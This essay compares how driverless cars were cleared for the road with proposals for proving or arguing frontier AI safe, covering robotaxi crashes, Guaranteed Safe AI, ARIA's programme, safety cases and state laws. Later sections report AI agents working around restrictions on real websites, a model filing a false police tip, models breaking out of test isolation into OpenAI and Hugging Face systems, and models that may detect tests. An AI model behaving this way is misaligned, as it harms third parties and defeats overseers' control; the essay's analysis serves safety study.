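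Each car followed a cautious rule, and a proof of its planner would have assumed that someone would answer the car's request within a reasonable time. During the blackout, that assumption failed for hundreds of requests at once. An analysis of the whole fleet could have predicted the queue, but only if an engineer had thought to include a citywide power cut. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report of a similar gap in assumptions, in which floods led Waymo to suspend service in Atlanta.

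### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a school street with children nearby.

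The car seems to have reacted quickly, so the dispute is over its speed before the child appeared. The formal RSS rule for hidden pedestrians can address that, because it requires the car to average less than the child's speed once the child is visible. Braking steadily from 17 mph to 6 mph gives an average of at least 11.5 mph, or 18.5 km/h. Mobileye's example assumed a child running at 10 km/h, which would mean the Waymo shared the blame. A nine-year-old at a full sprint might just reach 18 km/h. A proof could have guaranteed a lower approach speed only after someone had chosen that speed.

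### Two crashes that favour proof

A less serious crash is a better example of a fault that formal methods could have caught. In May 2024 an empty Waymo in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley. The car had detected the pole, but the software had assigned it a low damage score. Waymo recalled 672 cars to correct the score and the map. No one could have proved that this software's planner never chooses a path through a detected solid object when it can stop instead.

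In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had predicted the bus's motion from its front section, which its sensors could no longer detect, while the rear section was slowing down directly ahead. Cruise recalled 300 cars. A runtime monitor that applied the safe-distance formula to the nearest measured surface would probably have braked in time, regardless of the prediction for the rest of the bus.

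### Sorting the causes

The table classifies these incidents by whether a proof would have helped. This is an interpretation of the investigators' findings and the companies' accounts, since the investigators did not classify the incidents this way. Some entries could change as more evidence comes out.

| Incident | Main causes | Would a proof of the planner have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Perception and prediction; missing specification; company conduct | In part: the braking pause, but not the tracking failure |
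| Cruise, dragging | Perception; wrong specification; company conduct afterwards | Only with a different rule on moving after a collision |
| Waymo, school buses | Uncertain: planning logic or perception | Perhaps |
| Waymo, blackout | Environment outside the assumptions | No |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Disputed: speed near hidden pedestrians | Only with a stricter speed rule |
| Waymo, utility pole | Planning logic; map | Yes |
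| Cruise, bus | Prediction | Probably, with a monitor |

The school bus entry is the least certain because it depends on what the cars detected. The Tempe entry is also a judgement, since the missing allowance for pedestrians outside crossings could be called a failure of specification instead of perception. In Tempe and in the Cruise dragging, a different written rule might have reduced the harm even with the same faulty perception. Critics of formal methods tend to overlook this point in their favour. Engineers have to state a property before they can try to prove it, and they may then notice that the software was never meant to have it.

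Seven incidents are far too few to give meaningful percentages. They are also a biased sample, since they became known through injuries, recalls or news coverage. They would not include a planning error that engineers found by proof or testing and removed before release.

### Suspension and recall

Once the cars are on the road, authorities can also act on faults that no specification covered, as California did with Cruise and Arizona did with Uber. A federal recall of driving software is usually an over-the-air update, which the company has often installed before the recall filing is public. The filing still matters because the manufacturer has to describe the defect in a public document.

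These powers depend on prompt and honest information. Cruise's cars kept driving for 22 days after the dragging, with their response to collisions unchanged, partly because the DMV had not seen the whole video. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the school buses. The thresholds for federal crash reports rose in June 2025, so researchers have fewer trivial cases to read but also fewer early signs of trouble. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage by month and place, and warn that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

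When a fault surfaces only after deployment, somebody encounters it before the authorities know about it. Suppose a software fault injures one person per 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving about 560,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026, so the first injury would come after 18 days on average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than five months. A large fleet therefore reveals the fault much sooner, though not after fewer injuries, and the same delay leads to more injuries. Another 22 days at Waymo's pace would mean 12 million more miles and, on average, at least one more person hurt.

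## What carries over to frontier AI

A hidden fault in a robotaxi fleet injures people one at a time, and the authorities can stop the cars after the first injury. Some researchers fear that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could do harm that nobody could stop or repair. They have proposed requiring developers to prove an AI system safe before anyone uses it, a rule that hardly anyone proposed for cars.

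### Proof as a condition of release

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that equals people at most tasks, because even a superhuman system cannot do what is provably impossible. They proposed that developers write software that carries a machine-checkable proof of meeting its specification, an idea George Necula put forward in 1998. Chips would check the proof and would not run software without one. DNA synthesis machines and drones would make similar checks before carrying out an order.

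Tegmark and Omohundro expected the finished programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks looked too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, other AI tools would turn what it had learned into code, and a prover would verify the code.

They compared the rule to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it sells a medicine. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal for the same reason. The comparison is a good argument for a deployment gate but a poor one for requiring proof, because drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients.

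Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of methods. The group of 17 included Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Seshia from the Verified AI programme and Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. They want an AI system to come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
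- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model.

The lorry calculation had the same parts, but this world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Instead of proving perfect safety, the guarantee may give an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time.

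Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. A plain-English rule that a black-box AI interprets is Level 2. A hand-written formula for a limited property is Level 3, and Mobileye's formula for following distance would belong there. They rank world models on a separate scale, where a trained black-box simulator is Level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is Level 3.

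They also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *ε* is one in 10,000, this is 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. One answer is to approve a system for a short period and shut it down unless it passes again.

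Dalrymple and colleagues use cars to explain the limits of testing. They write that a million miles without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one per million miles in the same conditions. That is a little generous, since the rule of three only excludes rates above three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues worry more about people who try to make a system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

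### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics, built much of his case in 2024 on driverless cars. Companies had spent heavily on them and lives were at stake, yet no car came with a formal guarantee of how it would behave on the road. He thought it unrealistic to expect one for a harder problem, such as proving that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make a dangerous virus. He argued that a computer would have to simulate a human body to predict what a new virus does to people, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

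Dickson also objected that a buyer can check the logic of a proof about a machine but can't easily confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof. AI might help to build the models, but he expected that help to come only from systems so advanced that the danger would already have arrived.

Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model need not predict exactly what will happen, as long as it never excludes something that could. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. For a virus, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any sequence that might let the virus in. In the discussion below her essay, Omohundro suggested a simpler approach, in which a safety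 board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would have to refuse the rest.

Omohundro's list is much easier to build than Ammann's method, because it leaves the biology to the board instead of including it in the proof. Ammann acknowledges that her method would also reject some useful gene therapies. Autonomous vehicle engineers faced the same trade-off when they modelled other drivers.

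Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the 2024 paper but did not sign it, thinks it "risible" that anyone will get useful guarantees from such cautious models. He also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that proof is feasible, but general-purpose AI when arguing that it is urgent. Ammann partly concedes this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and thinks it suits power grids and supply chains better.

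One of her designs closely resembles the fallback manoeuvre in Althoff's cars. A complex controller runs the system, and a simple backup can take over. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the complex controller will always be safe, only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps. This works in a power grid if the backup can always restore a safe state. It is harder to say what the backup should be for a model that sends emails, because a sent email usually can't be taken back.

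### The British programme

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, expressed hope for a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ordinary frontier models were expected to acquire the necessary skills soon anyway.

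Ammann set out the new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. He moves the £18 million saved to software tools for modelling and proof, and writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society harder to damage, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall for connections between infrastructure such as power stations and water systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, Ammann leads the programme and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

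Dalrymple still thinks the original plan is technically possible. In a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, he says that it depended on every powerful country agreeing to use AI this way, and that China's drive to make its own advanced chips has ended that hope. He thinks a superhuman AI could still work safely inside a sealed computer if people gave it only problems with a single correct answer. The specification for a face mask, for example, might need 50 ranked tie-breakers on cost, weight, smoothness and so on, so that the AI could not hide anything in the design. He estimates that such tasks make up 5 to 12 per cent of the economy. He also says that no world-modelling tool is ready to try, and expects useful ones at the end of 2027.

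Dalrymple's forecast has changed more than his engineering approach. In January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. By July it was below 5 per cent, largely because long conversations with recent models had persuaded him that they were becoming wise. He admits he cannot pass this evidence on to anyone else, so a regulator cannot use it. He now wants proof tools so that well-behaved AI systems can show each other that their work is sound.

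Commenting on Ammann's essay, Omohundro held to the stronger position that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods. He argued that a complex system without a proof very likely has a hole, and that a capable AI will find it. Neither he nor Ammann points to a frontier model that anyone has proved safe.

### Safety cases for AI models

Other researchers borrowed the safety case instead. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted despite being able to cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

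The easiest safety argument to support is that a model lacks the ability to do harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August 2026 that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. From then on, the company had to rely on controls or trust. Carmakers don't have this problem, because a better car is no more able to do damage than a worse one.

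*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that companies could use safety cases for their own decisions and that governments could later require them. Like UL 4600, it leaves the choice of evidence open. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for the case to cover the whole system in its setting, including questions such as privacy and fairness. That makes the argument more complete, but a chatbot is used in so many settings that one document could hardly describe them all.

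OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This arrangement closely resembles Waymo's Safety Board, and the leaders have as much discretion in interpreting "sufficiently" as a carmaker has in interpreting "unreasonable risk".

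In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting this framework and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of this kind continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had introduced safety cases and required a review at each step, from research to use by staff to public release.

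The right time for these checks is different for frontier AI. A driverless car in a garage does not endanger the public, so a permit to use the road comes early enough. But a model that gains network access can act on other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it, so a check at public release would miss that period.

### What three state laws require

California requires a driverless taxi to have a state permit before it can carry the public. The state's AI law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

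An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these duties requires a developer to get an official's approval before a release, let alone to produce a proof. They are closer to the federal bills on driverless cars, under which a manufacturer writes and keeps its own safety case.

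Companies have begun to adapt their documentation to the new rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document meant to show how its practices match the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models that only its staff use. OpenAI also supports mandatory national requirements and Californian bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. A government would learn far more from having its own staff test a model than from reading a published framework. Whether those staff could also stop a release would depend on the law.

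### Operating conditions without a fence

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, proposed addressing the lack of a defined setting by having developers write an operational design domain (ODD) for an AI system, as carmakers do, and assess its risks within those conditions. For example, a company might approve a model only for summarising insurance claims. Assessors could then list the hazards, compare the model with human clerks and test it on real claims.

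The proposal works as long as the system stays within the conditions. A robotaxi's planner does not look for ways to leave them. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, searches for any sequence of actions that completes its task, and if a restriction blocks the task, some of those sequences will bypass it.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that one smaller model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but objected that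 Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI had a more serious case that year. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the tests relied mainly on isolation to contain them.

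These incidents can be sorted the same way as the robotaxi crashes. Isolation is a promising target for proof because engineers can state precisely that no data may leave a container except through one channel. If OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in the software that enforces such a rule, a proof could have exposed it. But Anthropic's evaluations included live internet access, so a verified container would have let the requests through, as its specification permitted. To rule them out, engineers would have had to specify which actions on which websites were acceptable, which is much harder than blocking the internet.

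### How a model differs from a car

The evidence that let cars onto the road depended on features of driving that a general-purpose model may lack.

| | Driverless taxi | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry people between two places | Whatever users ask |
| Conditions | Mapped streets, with limits on speed and weather | Any text, and any computer an agent can reach |
| Benchmark | Crash rates of human drivers in the same city | Available for some narrow tasks |
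| Harm from one failure | Usually limited to people nearby | From nothing to, possibly, a catastrophe |
| Small failures to learn from | Frequent minor crashes, with compulsory reports | Frequent bad answers, whose link to catastrophe is unknown |
| Deliberate attempts to cause failure | Uncommon | Routine |
| Earliest possible harm | First test drive | During training |

An important difference is that frontier AI lacks a human benchmark. Waymo can say that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but nobody knows how often an average person helps to build a biological weapon. Matching that rate would not reassure anyone if a billion people could consult the same model.

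Minor failures are also less informative for frontier AI. A fleet's everyday crashes provide at least some evidence about its risk of serious ones, but a chatbot's factual mistakes may provide none about whether it would help with an attack. Near misses such as the Hugging Face incident are more useful, if companies report them.

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion such requests could produce up to 300,000 failures. To lower that upper limit to three, the developer would need a billion trials without a failure.

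Running a billion trials is more feasible for a model than driving a billion hours is for a car. The developer can test the real software instead of a simulated copy, and can run thousands of trials at once. At a tenth of a cent each, a billion trials would cost a million dollars. But something has to grade a billion answers, and the requests must resemble those that users will make, including users who spend weeks looking for a wording that gets the model to misbehave. Testing a random sample of requests reveals little about the worst input a determined person can find.

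A second safeguard would help if it failed independently of the first. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several models to detect malicious requests, and compare this with a car's use of different sensors. If two safeguards each fail 3 times in 10,000 uses and their failures are unrelated, both fail together about 90 times in a billion. Mobileye multiplied failure rates in the same way for cameras and radar. Both calculations depend on the failures being unrelated, but a disguised request that fools one language model may well fool another that learned from similar text.

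A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on evaluation by experiment. It has happened with cars too. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests, but investigators could find the rule they had written in the code. A neural network may detect tests without anyone having programmed it to, and investigators cannot look up the rule it uses.

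Some of these differences disappear when a company uses a model for one narrow job. The AI insurance clerk in Khlaaf's scheme has a bounded task, a human benchmark and small failures that staff can count. The comparison with cars is close for this clerk but does not hold for the unrestricted model the company built it from.

### What cheap proofs change

Machines now find proofs much faster than expected when engineers first tried to verify cars. Tegmark and Omohundro report that by 2022 a program from Meta could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one standard collection. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the system's proof, which the proof-checking program Lean had verified. The next month another AI system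 proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

This removes a real obstacle, because few people could guide a proof by hand, and Selvaraj's tool failed to verify code that a stronger prover might handle. A company could now hope to re-verify its planner after every update, or to verify the software that isolates a model. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which the verified operating-system kernel seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including in a crewed helicopter. AI could make such work routine by reducing the labour that has kept it rare.

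But a mathematical conjecture is already a complete specification. Everyone agreed on what the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture stated before anyone proved it. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called two of the four steps in their plan really hard: generating the code and proving that it meets its specification. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. The car projects, in which nobody could specify a pedestrian, suggest that writing the specification was the harder part.

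Ammann now also writes that as proof becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people examine them. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists doing the remaining work of checking the models of the world that such proofs would depend on.

Faster provers could make a bad specification more dangerous. A person might find by chance an error like the one Selvaraj found, in which a car that never brakes counts as safe. A program rewarded for every completed proof would in effect search for such errors across millions of attempts. ARIA argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. That is right when the specification matches what its writers meant, but the checker will also accept a proof that exploits an error in the specification.

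The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a warning from mathematics. Researchers had proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Their theorems remain correct, like the braking theorem on a wet road, but they are no longer a reason to think those problems are hard.

### Three lessons from the same cars

Critics such as Dickson take the history of driverless cars to show that proof is the wrong requirement for deployment. Companies with strong incentives to guarantee safety chose other evidence, and their best fleet now injures fewer people than human drivers do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He and others could add that a rule nobody can satisfy works as a ban, and that the public would lose whatever good the technology might have done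 in the meantime. RAND made a similar point about waiting for perfect cars.

Tegmark and Omohundro can accept this history and still reject the conclusion. Cars improved because people survived to investigate the crashes and because California could suspend a fleet. If a single failure of an advanced AI could be permanent, there would be no chance to fix the system afterward. The good record of robotaxis does not weaken this serious objection, but the objection shows only that learning from accidents may be unavailable. If proof is also unavailable, as it may be, the argument supports "you just don't build it", which Dalrymple calls the extreme answer, or keeping the system switched off.

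The third lesson is to formally verify the small parts, such as the container, the cryptography and the model's shutdown switch. Engineers would then argue in a safety case that verifying those parts is enough. Cars offer the best support for this approach, since runtime monitors and distance rules could have caught some real faults, while perception still needed tests and road data. The approach also fits the work that ARIA now funds. The approach is weakest in the part of the safety case about the model itself, where the evidence is thinnest and an error could matter most.

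A developer that cannot complete that part can still stop. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It did not need a formal proof to stop or anyone else's permission to resume.
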